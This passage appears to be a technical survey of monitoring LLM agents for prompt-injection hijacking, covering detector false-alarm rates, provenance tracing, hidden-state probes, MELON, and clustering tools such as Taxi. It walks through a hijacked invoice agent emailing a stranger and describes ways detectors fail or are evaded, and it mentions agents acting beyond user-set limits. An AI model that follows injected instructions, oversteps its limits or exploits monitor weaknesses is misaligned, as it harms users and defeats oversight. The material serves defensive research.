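An alarm can come before the last step but after the harm. The last step of the invoice run is the answer to the clerk, so an alarm right after the email would count as early. The share of early alarms is also easy to inflate. When researchers in one experiment gave every step of an unsafe run the full unsafe label during training, early detection rose from 41% to 87%, but only 57% of the early alarms were correct on a set where half the runs were unsafe anyway.

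The same thing seems to happen when the system moves to new data. On a different security benchmark, it flagged 79% of the unsafe runs early after training on ATBench, compared with 56% after training on that benchmark itself. But accuracy fell from 95% to 77%, and the average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.70. Li and colleagues count the higher rate of early flags as an improvement, but the drops in accuracy and AUROC suggest that the system had simply become more likely to raise an alarm.

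### False alarms when attacks are rare

All these test sets contain far more bad runs than a company is likely to see. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, 100 of which are bad, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It finds 90 of the bad runs and flags 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false alarms. Its precision is $90/(90+999)$, or about 8%. In general,

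$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of bad runs, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be genuine, the company would need a false-positive rate of 0.09%.

Published detectors fall well short of that. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall on its main test imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. At the same company, it would find 91 of the bad runs and raise almost 5,000 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The best clinic result for TraceAegis implies a false-positive rate of about 3%.

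Scoring individual steps makes the problem worse. If each step of a 100-step run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 63% of harmless runs will contain at least one. Requiring several suspicious steps would reduce false alarms, but it would miss an attack that takes only one step, such as the email.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of such detectors, including those of Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis and TrajAD. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal runs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of runs, and no evaluation varied that share. In the paper's own tests, a simple classifier based on tool names and features such as run length had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false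 alarms for each attack it correctly flagged.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless runs. The 7.6% figure came from a test in which 27% of the harmless runs were hard cases, which detectors easily mistake for attacks. Precision would have been 11.7% with only easy cases and 3.9% with only hard ones. A company therefore can't use a published figure to predict how many false alarms it will get, and has to measure this on its own ordinary runs.

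A detector with 8% precision can still be useful. It narrows 100,000 runs to 1,089, few enough for a language model to read closely before a person sees any of them.

### New tools and new benchmarks

Embeddings have a clear advantage when an agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt a published detector that embeds each step and feeds the vectors to a small transformer. They trained it on four areas of work, such as email and banking, and tested it on a fifth area with entirely different tools. Its AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while that of a detector that identified tools only by name fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. An unfamiliar name gave the second detector no information, whereas an encoder can place a new tool near similar ones.

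The alarm threshold transferred less well to the new areas. In three of them, the embedding detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, its recall fell to 35% and 62%. So even a detector that still ranks runs well needs a new threshold when its agents start work in a new area.

The detectors, which were trained on synthetic runs from AgentDrift, then failed completely on AgentDojo, a benchmark that records real models under attack in simulated workplaces.

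| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and run features | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Order of tools | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Word counts | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.996 |

All the figures are AUROC, and those in the middle column are no better than guessing. The near-perfect scores elsewhere come largely from quirks of the data. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training runs and 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, the attackers' five fixed phrases were enough for an AUROC of 0.998. An attacker could exploit other shallow clues. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected text in AgentDrift reduced the embedding detector's recall from 80% to 53%, although the researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool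 an agent.

A language model trained on neither benchmark did transfer. AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta, gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The prompt leaves out tool outputs, so text on a malicious web page can't reach the monitor directly. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo and flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 32%. However, Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, and on AgentDrift its precision would be only 5%.

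## Tracing actions and outputs to their sources

When a detector flags the email in the invoice run, someone still has to trace its provenance (the sources and earlier steps it came from) to find out why the agent sent it. Software can record which texts the model received before each action, but not which of them shaped the action. A monitor has to infer that, either by comparing the action's content with the texts or by repeating the decision with some of them left out.

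### The invoice run as a provenance graph

The standard vocabulary for recorded provenance comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an email.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a tool is an activity.
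- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. In this sense, the clerk and the supplier are agents too.

Named relations connect the three types. For the email, the main ones are these:

| Item | Relation | Connected to |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing step 3 (activity) | used | The clerk's request (entity) |
| Choosing step 3 | used | The text of the invoice (entity) |
| Choosing step 3 | used | The text of the web page (entity) |
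| The call to `send_email` (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Choosing step 3 |
| Sending the email (activity) | used | The call to `send_email` |
| The email (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Sending the email |
| Sending the email | wasAssociatedWith | The AI agent (agent) |
| The AI agent | actedOnBehalfOf | The clerk (agent) |
| The text of the web page | wasAttributedTo | The supplier (agent) |

This graph connects the email to the web page, which the parent field in the trace doesn't do. An investigator can trace the email back to the call, the choice of step 3, the page and finally the supplier, an outsider. The graph also records that the agent was acting for the clerk, so an investigator can tell that she didn't send the email herself.

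However, the same graph connects the email to the request and the invoice, because the model received all three texts before it chose step 3. If the model receives the full history at every step of a 100-step run, the graph connects the last action to everything before it.

PROV has another relation, wasDerivedFrom, which links an entity to one that influenced it. W3C points out that a chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. If a painter mixes some paint but never applies it, we wouldn't normally say that the painting derives from that paint. The standard deliberately does not specify how to decide such cases. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, adds relations such as "support" and "contradict", which software can establish only by comparing the contents of the records.

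### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to language models. It represents an AI agent as a special kind of PROV agent, and each tool call or model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. Tool calls and model calls therefore appear in the same graph as ordinary computing tasks and the data they process.

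The open-source system Flowcept collects records while an agent is running. A programmer adds one line of code above each tool, and Flowcept then stores the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the language model stores each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings.

The researchers demonstrated the system on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of several settings, other software scores them, and an agent based on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer can trace a strange choice back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, or forward to every later choice it may have affected.

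The forward search is especially useful after an injection. Once a company knows that the supplier's page is malicious, it can list every action by any agent whose prompt contained the page. The graph includes every possible influence, which is an advantage for this purpose. Souza and colleagues report no figures for accuracy or for how much the recording slows the work. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

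### Matching claims with passages

To narrow down the possible sources, a monitor can compare an output with each text the agent had read:

1. It splits the answer, or the arguments of a tool call, into claims small enough to have a single source. The agent's answer to the clerk contains three: the supplier is Northgate, the amount is €1,840, and payment is due on the 30th.
2. It uses the recorded graph to collect every passage that the model had received by that step, including the request and any standing instructions.
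3. It looks for exact matches of details such as addresses, amounts and account numbers.
4. It encodes the claims and passages and computes their similarities, with a separate scale for each kind of pair.
5. It ranks the passages for each claim and keeps the best few.
6. If even the best score is below a threshold, it reports that it found no source.

For the email, the third step is enough to find the page, because the recipient's address appears on it word for word. Embeddings are more useful when the agent has paraphrased its source.

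The threshold must rise with the number of passages, because more comparisons produce more false matches. The simplest way to set it is to compare each of many claims with every passage from an unrelated run and record the best score. If 1% of these scores exceed the threshold, about 1% of claims without a source will be given a false one, provided the runs are of similar length.

A claim without a source can still be true. If the agent adds up three invoices, the total may not appear in any of them. A claim may also come from the model's training. But a due date that appears in nothing the agent read is worth checking.

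### Sources behind earlier steps

Agents often rely on their own earlier conclusions, which can hide the original source. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent based this statement on its earlier conclusion that the customer was eligible, which it had drawn from the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a booking record. It had looked up that record with the customer's ID. A single-pass search for the statement's source gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance eligibility.

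Their method, Tokengeist, repeats the search. It scores every earlier sentence, gives each message the score of its highest-scoring sentence and keeps up to three messages. If one of these is the agent's own, the method searches for that message's sources too. If one is a tool output, the method goes to the call that produced it. A path ends at a user message or the system's instructions, and the search stops after eight rounds by default.

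The test covered 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. A single pass found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the scoring model, while the repeated search found between 82% and 94%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people reviewed only a sample of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors probably don't explain such a large improvement. Repeating the search helped with all five scoring methods, including cosine similarity between embeddings.

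Tokengeist keeps a source if its score is at least 85% of the best score at that step. Tang and colleagues prefer this to a fixed cut-off because the scores' scale varies between methods and between parts of a conversation. But the best source always passes this test, even if it's a poor match, so a monitor still needs a fixed cut-off to report that it found no source.

Security monitoring also needs a different rule for where to stop tracing. A trace of the invoice run's email would lead back to the supplier's page, then to the call that opened the page, and might end at the clerk's request. That path is correct, but a reader who saw only its end would blame the clerk. A monitor should therefore mark any text from outside the company as a source in its own right.

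### Innocent reasons for a close match

In the worked example with three-coordinate vectors, the email had a similarity of 0.94 to the page and 0.36 to the clerk's request. This is good evidence that the page influenced the email, but such a match could have three other causes.

Similarity can't show which source the agent followed when two sources contain the same information. For example, if the company's standing instructions and the supplier's page both contain the bookkeeper's address, an email to the bookkeeper will match both.

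The content may already have been in the model's training data. An agent that writes "payment is normally due within 30 days" may be repeating a common business rule, even if a page it has just read contains the same sentence.

The clerk may have asked the agent to follow the page, for example by writing "send the invoices to the address on the supplier's site". In that case the page did determine the recipient, but the agent was doing what the clerk asked. So proving that a source caused an action isn't enough to show that the agent was hijacked.

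### Removing a source

A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the output changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) made this practical for language models and distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to make it. If an agent misreads "due on the 30th" as "due on the 13th", the misread line caused its answer even though no source supports it.

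ContextCite divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and removes random subsets of them. Each time, it measures the probability $p(v)$ that the model would produce the original statement. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. Suppose the agent would send the email with probability 0.9 when the page's last line is present and 0.01 when it's missing. Removing the line lowers the left side of the formula from 2.2 to −4.6, so its weight is about 6.8.

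Removing random subsets also helps when two sources contain the same instruction. Suppose the left side is 4 if at least one of the two is present and −4 if both are missing. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one source at a time gives both a score of 0. With random removal, the average is 4 when the first source is present. When it's missing, the second is present half the time, so the average is 0. Each source therefore gets a weight of 4 before LASSO shrinks it.

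The researchers tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, using two small models. With only 32 random removals, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, single-source removal and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The comparison somewhat favours ContextCite because they judged every method by how well it predicted the effects of removing sources.

When the context contained an injected instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This result is encouraging for investigating an email already known to be suspicious, but it isn't a detection rate, because harmless outputs also have a most influential source.

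### Removing the request as well

For an agent's action, the test only has to repeat the model's decision, and the software doesn't carry out the new action. Nobody needs to restore files or websites, as they would when replaying a run to find a faulty step. Removing the clerk's request as well as the page gives four possible results:

| | Agent still sends the email without the page | Agent doesn't send it without the page |
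|---|---|---|
| **Still sends it without the request** | Another source is enough, such as a standing instruction or a copy of the page's text | The page probably caused the email by itself |
| **Doesn't send it without the request** | The request probably caused the email | The email needs both, as when the clerk asks the agent to follow the page |

A single repetition can mislead because the agent's choices are partly random. Probabilities are more reliable, but the company must be able to get them from the model.

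*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison as a defence. Just before a privileged action, such as sending an email, the system removes one source at a time. If an untrusted text influences the action more than the user's request does, the system cleans that text. It also hides the agent's earlier reasoning, because an instruction from the untrusted text might remain there after the text is removed.

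### Costs and facts the model already knows

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 removals per statement. At 32 per action, checking every action in a 100-step run would take 3,200 extra passes through the model, some over very long contexts. CausalArmor saves computation by testing only privileged actions. The invoice run has one such action and three main texts to remove (the request, the invoice and the page), so three extra passes would be enough.

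Other successors reduce the computation needed for each test. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns from removal experiments how to combine a model's attention weights. Once trained, it can score sources without removing any. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate the effect of removing each source, with a mathematical guarantee. It also lists existing ways to save work, such as reusing earlier computations, testing groups of sources before individual ones, and using a smaller model as a stand-in.

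None of this solves the problem of passages that repeat facts the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that removing such a passage may not change the answer. The passage then scores close to zero, just like an irrelevant one.

One study compared each model with a version trained further on some of the documents, and checked whether attribution methods still ranked the passages in the same order. For Llama 3 8B, agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across ContextCite and three other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The study also tested whether the attribution scores could show if the model took a fact from the context or already knew it, and concluded that they couldn't.

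This weakness matters most for factual claims. Removal tests should be more reliable for injected instructions, because a model is unlikely to know details such as an attacker's email address from its training.

### TaskTracker

A monitor can also compare a model's hidden states before and after it reads a retrieved text. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, called TaskTracker. The model should still represent the same task if the text contains only information, but it may represent a new one if the text contains an instruction.

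The software first gives the model only the user's task, followed by a prompt to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model doesn't write the list. Instead, the software takes the hidden state at the last token, $h_{\text{task}}$. It then repeats this with the task and the retrieved text together to get $h_{\text{task+text}}$, and subtracts:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{task+text}} - h_{\text{task}}$$

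A linear classifier uses $\Delta$ to predict whether the text contains an instruction. In the invoice run, it could raise an alarm as soon as the agent read the supplier's page, before the agent chose to send anything.

The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples, mainly by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting other tasks into some of the paragraphs. The inserted tasks in the training data were all harmless, but the test data included malicious ones. With the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.99 for all six models, which had 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

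The classifier can distinguish altered paragraphs from harmless ones even when both contain the same questions. In one test, where the questions were a natural part of the harmless paragraphs, the classifier had an AUROC of only 0.58 at an early layer of one model but 0.997 at a later layer.

A private collection of about 13,000 examples was harder. It included longer documents, several languages, code, synthetic emails and tool use. The table compares TaskTracker, which reads the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter model, with two text classifiers (Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard).

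| Detector | AUROC, main test set | AUROC, private collection |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker after retraining | | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

Prompt Shields had an advantage on the private collection because it was trained on similar data. Retraining on such data gave TaskTracker the same advantage. A company that uses TaskTracker should therefore expect to retrain it on texts like those its agents read.

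TaskTracker detects that the model has recognised an instruction, whether or not the model follows it. Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances for injected tasks that the model carried out and those it ignored. Another test had a model summarise ordinary chatbot conversations, which are full of requests. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean paragraphs and 1.57 for paragraphs with injected tasks. The average for the conversations fell to 0.54 when the prompt strongly emphasised ignoring any requests in them. An agent that regularly reads emails may therefore cause many false alarms unless its prompt is equally clear about ignoring requests in the emails.

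The method needs two passes through the model but generates no text, so it takes less compute than a judge that writes a verdict. The method requires access to the model's hidden states. The researchers didn't test whether a classifier trained on one version of a model still works after the model has been fine-tuned. As a possible solution, they suggest using a second, unchanging model for detection, which could be smaller than the main one.

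### Later tests of similar probes

Later studies give reasons to be cautious about the high scores of probes, which are classifiers that read hidden states. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests probes on tool outputs that contain a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting. A probe should not flag these, but as the title suggests, probes can learn features of the conversation as well as signs of an injection. *DriftNet* (2026), which detects injections from the trace alone, cites another study in which near-perfect AUROC could come from irrelevant patterns in the data. Neither study retested TaskTracker, so these results only suggest that it may have the same problem.

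AUROC can also rise while a detector becomes less useful. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluated a small text classifier called Sheltron with and without the user's request. Including the request raised its AUROC on one test from 0.86 to 0.91. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the share of injections it caught fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its usual false-positive rate on the clean tool outputs of one benchmark rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron reads text rather than hidden states, but the same caution applies to TaskTracker because its published results are mainly AUROC on test sets in which half the examples contain an injection.

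### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, compare what the agent does with and without the user's request. If the agent would make the same tool call without the request, something it has read is probably directing it. The method works as follows:

1. Before each action, the software makes a second copy of the model's input. It keeps all the tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt, which asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
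2. The model chooses an action for this masked input, and the software stores any tool calls without running them.
3. The software describes each stored call, and each call the real agent is about to make, in plain language and turns the descriptions into vectors.
4. If a real call has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any stored call, the software stops the agent before the call runs.

In symbols, MELON raises an alarm if

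$$\max_{c \in C,\; h \in H} \cos\bigl(\phi(c), \phi(h)\bigr) > 0.8$$

where $C$ contains the calls the agent is about to make, $H$ contains all the calls stored so far, and $\phi$ is the encoder. Storing earlier calls matters because the real agent may work on the user's task first and turn to the injected one several steps later, while the masked agent does so immediately.

In the invoice run, the masked agent would probably also email the address on the page, so the two calls would match. MELON compares emails by recipient and ignores their text, so two differently worded emails to the same address count as similar.

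The researchers tested MELON on AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four types of attack, and the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, MELON | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
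| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

Comparing only the tool calls was essential, because also comparing the text the agent wrote alongside them raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in the hardest test from 0.95% to 17.33%. The success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% at similarity thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, probably because a hijacked agent makes almost the same call in both runs, which any threshold in that range would catch.

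MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls and stops some legitimate work. With GPT-4o, it raised nine false alarms on the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks. They may be, but MELON still stops the agent when a user deliberately requests such a task. The number of completed tasks fell from 78 to 66, so false alarms explain at most nine of the twelve lost tasks.

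An attack can also succeed without a matching tool call. The researchers examined 66 attacks that MELON missed, and in 73% of them the attacker's goal required only a written answer, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive. MELON doesn't check the agent's answers, so a monitor would need to compare them with their sources separately.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the results of many different neutral prompts. If the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for hijacked ones, and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the chance of an error with $n$ prompts is at most

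$$e^{-2n(0.2)^2}$$

With 100 prompts, this is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. However, the proof treats the prompts' errors as independent. All the masked runs use the same model and read the same page, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The company would also have to pay for 100 masked decisions at every step.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) later reported much less favourable results for MELON, after testing several defences on newly generated attack cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 20% with MELON. The difference may be a single case, because the published percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. The result provides no sign that MELON protected agents on these cases, though it doesn't show that MELON makes them less safe. PromptArmor reduced the rate to 7.5% while the agent still completed 90% of its tasks. CaMeL reduced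 it to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

In the same study, none of the older attacks it selected succeeded, even without a defence, because it used a recent model. Old attacks are therefore a poor test of whether a defence still helps. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks that adapt to the defence, found that most defences that stopped a fixed attack let through a substantial share of the adaptive ones. Before relying on any of these methods, a company should test it on its current model against attacks written after the method was published.

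## Overseeing many agents with a map of their steps

Tracing an email to its source helps once someone suspects the email. But a company whose agents take millions of steps a month first has to find out what those steps contain, and nobody can read them all. If every step has a vector, software can group similar steps, and a reviewer can start with a few dozen groups instead of millions of steps.

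### Building and using the map

The usual procedure resembles Clio's, but it groups single steps instead of whole conversations. It has five parts:

1. An algorithm such as k-means divides the step vectors into clusters.
2. A language model reads a small sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a name, such as "emailing invoices to the bookkeeper".
3. Software assigns each new step to the cluster with the nearest centre.
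4. The software counts the steps in each cluster every day and looks for clusters that are new or growing.
5. It sends a selection of steps to a reviewer, who can be a person or a language model.

This takes little compute because the language model reads only samples. With 30 clusters and 20 samples from each, it reads 600 steps, whether the company's agents took ten thousand steps or ten million.

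The third part has a weakness, because every step has a nearest centre, even a step unlike anything the agents have done before. The email to the stranger would join the cluster of outgoing emails. The software should also store each step's similarity to its centre. If 99% of past emails have a similarity above 0.80 to the centre and the new one has 0.62, it fits poorly and is worth checking. Clustering only the poor fits, say once a week, can reveal a new kind of behaviour that the old map has no cluster for.

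A cluster's growth is easier to interpret if we count the runs that enter it, as a share of all runs, instead of counting steps. This adjusts for busy days and counts each run only once, however many steps it repeats. For example, if 0.2% of all steps normally fall into a cluster of refused logins, we would expect about 100 of them on a day with 50,000 steps. If the steps were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, so 160 refused logins would be six standard deviations above the average. But a single agent stuck in a loop can produce the extra 60 in one run.

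A map like this is better at finding repeated behaviour than single events. K-means places its centres where there are many steps, so one strange email among a million steps won't get a cluster of its own. A company still needs to score individual steps to catch events like that.

### Taxi's data layer

Taxi, the system Dar described in November 2026, follows this procedure. The security company Rival developed it, and the description is Rival's own technical report, not an independent test.

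Taxi stores the text and embedding of each step in a team's runs in a shared database, so the team only has to load and encode each step once. Separate loading programs convert runs from different logging tools into the same layout. Each user can filter the runs and build a tree of clusters, called a taxonomy in Taxi.

A published taxonomy never changes, and any edit creates a new version. When new runs arrive, Taxi assigns their steps under the current version without changing the clusters. If software recalculated the clusters every night, someone monitoring the agents could see a cluster grow simply because its boundary had moved. The data and the taxonomy have separate version numbers, so a company can also sort last year's runs into this year's categories.

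### Vectors, text patterns and decision models

Taxi can assign steps to categories in three ways, which Dar compares with using an ordinary language model:

| Method | Cost per step | After a change to the categories | Steps covered | What defines a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap | All | Closeness to a centre |
| Text pattern | None | Cheap | Some | Wording |
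| Decision model | Medium | Run the model again | All | A written definition |
| Generative language model | High | Run the model again | All | A written definition |

The costs are only relative, since Dar gives no prices. A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing prose. TypeSafe AI introduced one called Jev in September 2026. In Taxi, the answers always include "None of these", and a step gets no category at that level if the model's confidence is too low. These rules keep unfamiliar steps from being forced into the nearest group.

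A tree can use different methods at different levels. For the invoice agent, a text pattern could collect every call to `send_email` without calling a model. A decision model could then sort those emails by definitions such as "sends a company document to an outside address". If 2% of a million steps are emails, this takes 20,000 model calls instead of a million.

When Taxi sorts steps this way, the decision model receives only the text of the action, so a definition can't depend on what the clerk asked for. Taxi also has "evaluators", which are checks that a team writes once it understands a problem, to catch it if it returns. An evaluator can use the decision model to answer a yes-or-no question about all the actions in a run, and a team can add other records, such as the request. Each evaluator can also include a list of past runs that it should fail. If it passes one of them, Taxi reports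 an error in the check instead of a clean result.

### Checking clusters before naming them

In Taxi's simplest mode, a language model names each cluster from a few steps near its centre, without seeing the other clusters. In the more careful mode, a coding agent starts with roughly 8 to 30 clusters and treats each as a proposal. It reads steps from each cluster's centre and edge, along with a varied sample. It splits a cluster if the steps at the edge show a different activity, and considers merging two clusters if their centres have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more. It names the clusters last and compares all the names, so that they describe behaviour and contrast with each other.

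The edge of a cluster matters most for security. A cluster named "emailing invoices to the bookkeeper" might contain 2,000 emails to the bookkeeper and one to a stranger. A sample from the centre would probably miss the email to the stranger, and a reviewer who trusted the name would never open the cluster.

### Taxi on 87,140 steps

Dar demonstrates Taxi on SastBench, a public test in which agents decide whether security warnings from source-code scanners are real. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) worked through 2,737 warnings with the same tools, producing 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps. About 89% of the warnings were false.

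A database query showed that all four models were wrong about the same 574 warnings. Dar would have expected about 120 shared errors if the models had made mistakes independently. A text search of the file paths traced 265 of the 574 to a single project. The models classified 58% of that project's warnings as real, but only 5% are labelled real in the benchmark. The code looked exploitable, so the labels may be wrong, or the benchmark may count older flaws as false alarms.

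Dar then built two maps of the same steps. The first used only text patterns and had 29 final categories, which described what the agent was doing, such as tracing data through a program or recovering from an error. The second grouped steps by tool and then by embedding. Its 36 categories mostly described the subject of the code, such as database queries or web forms. Embeddings tend to group by topic, so a company that wants a map of behaviour may have to build part of it from patterns or definitions.

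The map by subject was still useful because it showed a difference in accuracy that the average over all warnings would have hidden. All four models were right only about a quarter of the time on warnings about web-page code and network encryption, but they were nearly always right on warnings about third-party code and code that never ran in production.

Dar learned less from the order of behaviours. Knowing an agent's current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about its next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, equivalent to going from about 18 equally likely options to ten. Also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it very little further. With so many plausible next steps, one unexpected step is weak evidence of trouble.

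Dar also compared how often each behaviour occurred in different runs. Runs by two different models on the same warning had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, while runs by one model on two different warnings averaged 0.29. Unrelated runs averaged 0.23. This favours setting a baseline for each kind of task rather than for each model, at least when agents share a framework, as these did.

In the most unusual runs, the agent read test files, templates and configuration files, and in most of these runs it correctly dismissed the warning. By looking at rare runs, Dar found unusual places in the code more often than mistakes.

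### Plain text search

Plain text search was useful on SastBench too, because agents' steps are worded regularly. A text search had found the problematic project, and pattern matching showed how the models' tools failed. About half of Claude's failures were searches that found nothing, while the Gemini models mostly ran into limits on file size or tried to open missing files.

Dar also cites *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen et al., 2026) as evidence that grep, a standard text-search tool, often beats embeddings. That study is about how agents search for information, so it only indirectly supports using text search on agent traces. The LIMIT test gives similar evidence, since keyword search beat encoders as long as the wording matched.

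Text patterns fail when the meaning depends on the whole sentence. A pattern for "the input is sanitised" also matches an agent's remark that a function prevents only one kind of attack. For such questions, Dar used a decision model to classify 1,546 verdicts that a warning was real, based on whether the agent had shown how an attacker could reach the code. The verdicts were right 18% of the time when the agent had shown this and 9% of the time when it had not.

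Text search works better for exact strings, such as an email address, an error code or a tool name. Embeddings are more useful when nobody knows the categories yet or when agents describe the same behaviour in different words.

### Problems that Taxi found and its limits

Dar lists five problems that users found in their own agents by using clusters. In one, a tool wrongly reported "no matches" for valid searches. The agents tried something else and often completed their tasks, so no single run looked broken, but a large cluster of empty searches revealed the fault. Another cluster showed agents investigating things outside the limits the user had set. The other three showed agents looking up the same unchanging fact in run after run, trying to use a program that nobody had installed, and failing to log in with an expired password or key.

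Most of these clusters came from the simple mode. Dar presents the cases as anecdotes, so they can't show how many problems the map missed.

The report describes several limits. Long steps are hard to cluster because they may contain code unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Behaviour also changes over time, so using an old taxonomy can put new behaviour into outdated categories. Rival added the decision models only recently and hasn't tested them across the whole system.

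Taxi also needs further work before it can support teams of agents. Suppose one agent reads the supplier's page and asks a second agent to send the email. Both steps could fall into ordinary clusters, and only the link between the two runs would show that the second agent acted on text from a stranger. A company can record which agent assigned each task, but the map won't show that connection by itself.

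### Docent, AutoTraceGT and fixed vocabularies

Some systems have a language model read the runs before clustering begins. Transluce, an AI research organisation, released one called Docent in 2025. Transluce's *Analysis plans* gives the example question "Does the agent attempt to access files that don't exist?" A model answers the question separately for each run, and a later step groups the answers by cause.

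Having a language model read every run can answer questions that distances between vectors cannot, but it takes far more computation. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, one run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens each, 10,000 runs contain 2 billion tokens. If the model cost $1 per million tokens, one question would cost $2,000, and an unrelated question would cost about as much again. Docent can reduce this cost by first selecting runs with a database query, such as those in which a new model did worse than the old one. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, its reports cite every run behind each claim, so a reviewer can check the claims.

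AutoTraceGT, which Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, introduced in August, doesn't need a question in advance. It automates grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list:

1. A language model labels behaviours in each run, with the step numbers and a short quotation as evidence.
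2. A second model groups the labels from a batch of runs into categories.
3. A third compares these with a running codebook, then merges them into existing categories or adds new ones.
4. The process stops when several batches in a row add almost no new categories.
5. A last model writes an account of how the categories fit together.

The researchers compared the codebooks with categories of failure that experts had drawn up for three benchmarks.

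| Benchmark | Human categories recovered | AutoTraceGT categories with a human match | Individual failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

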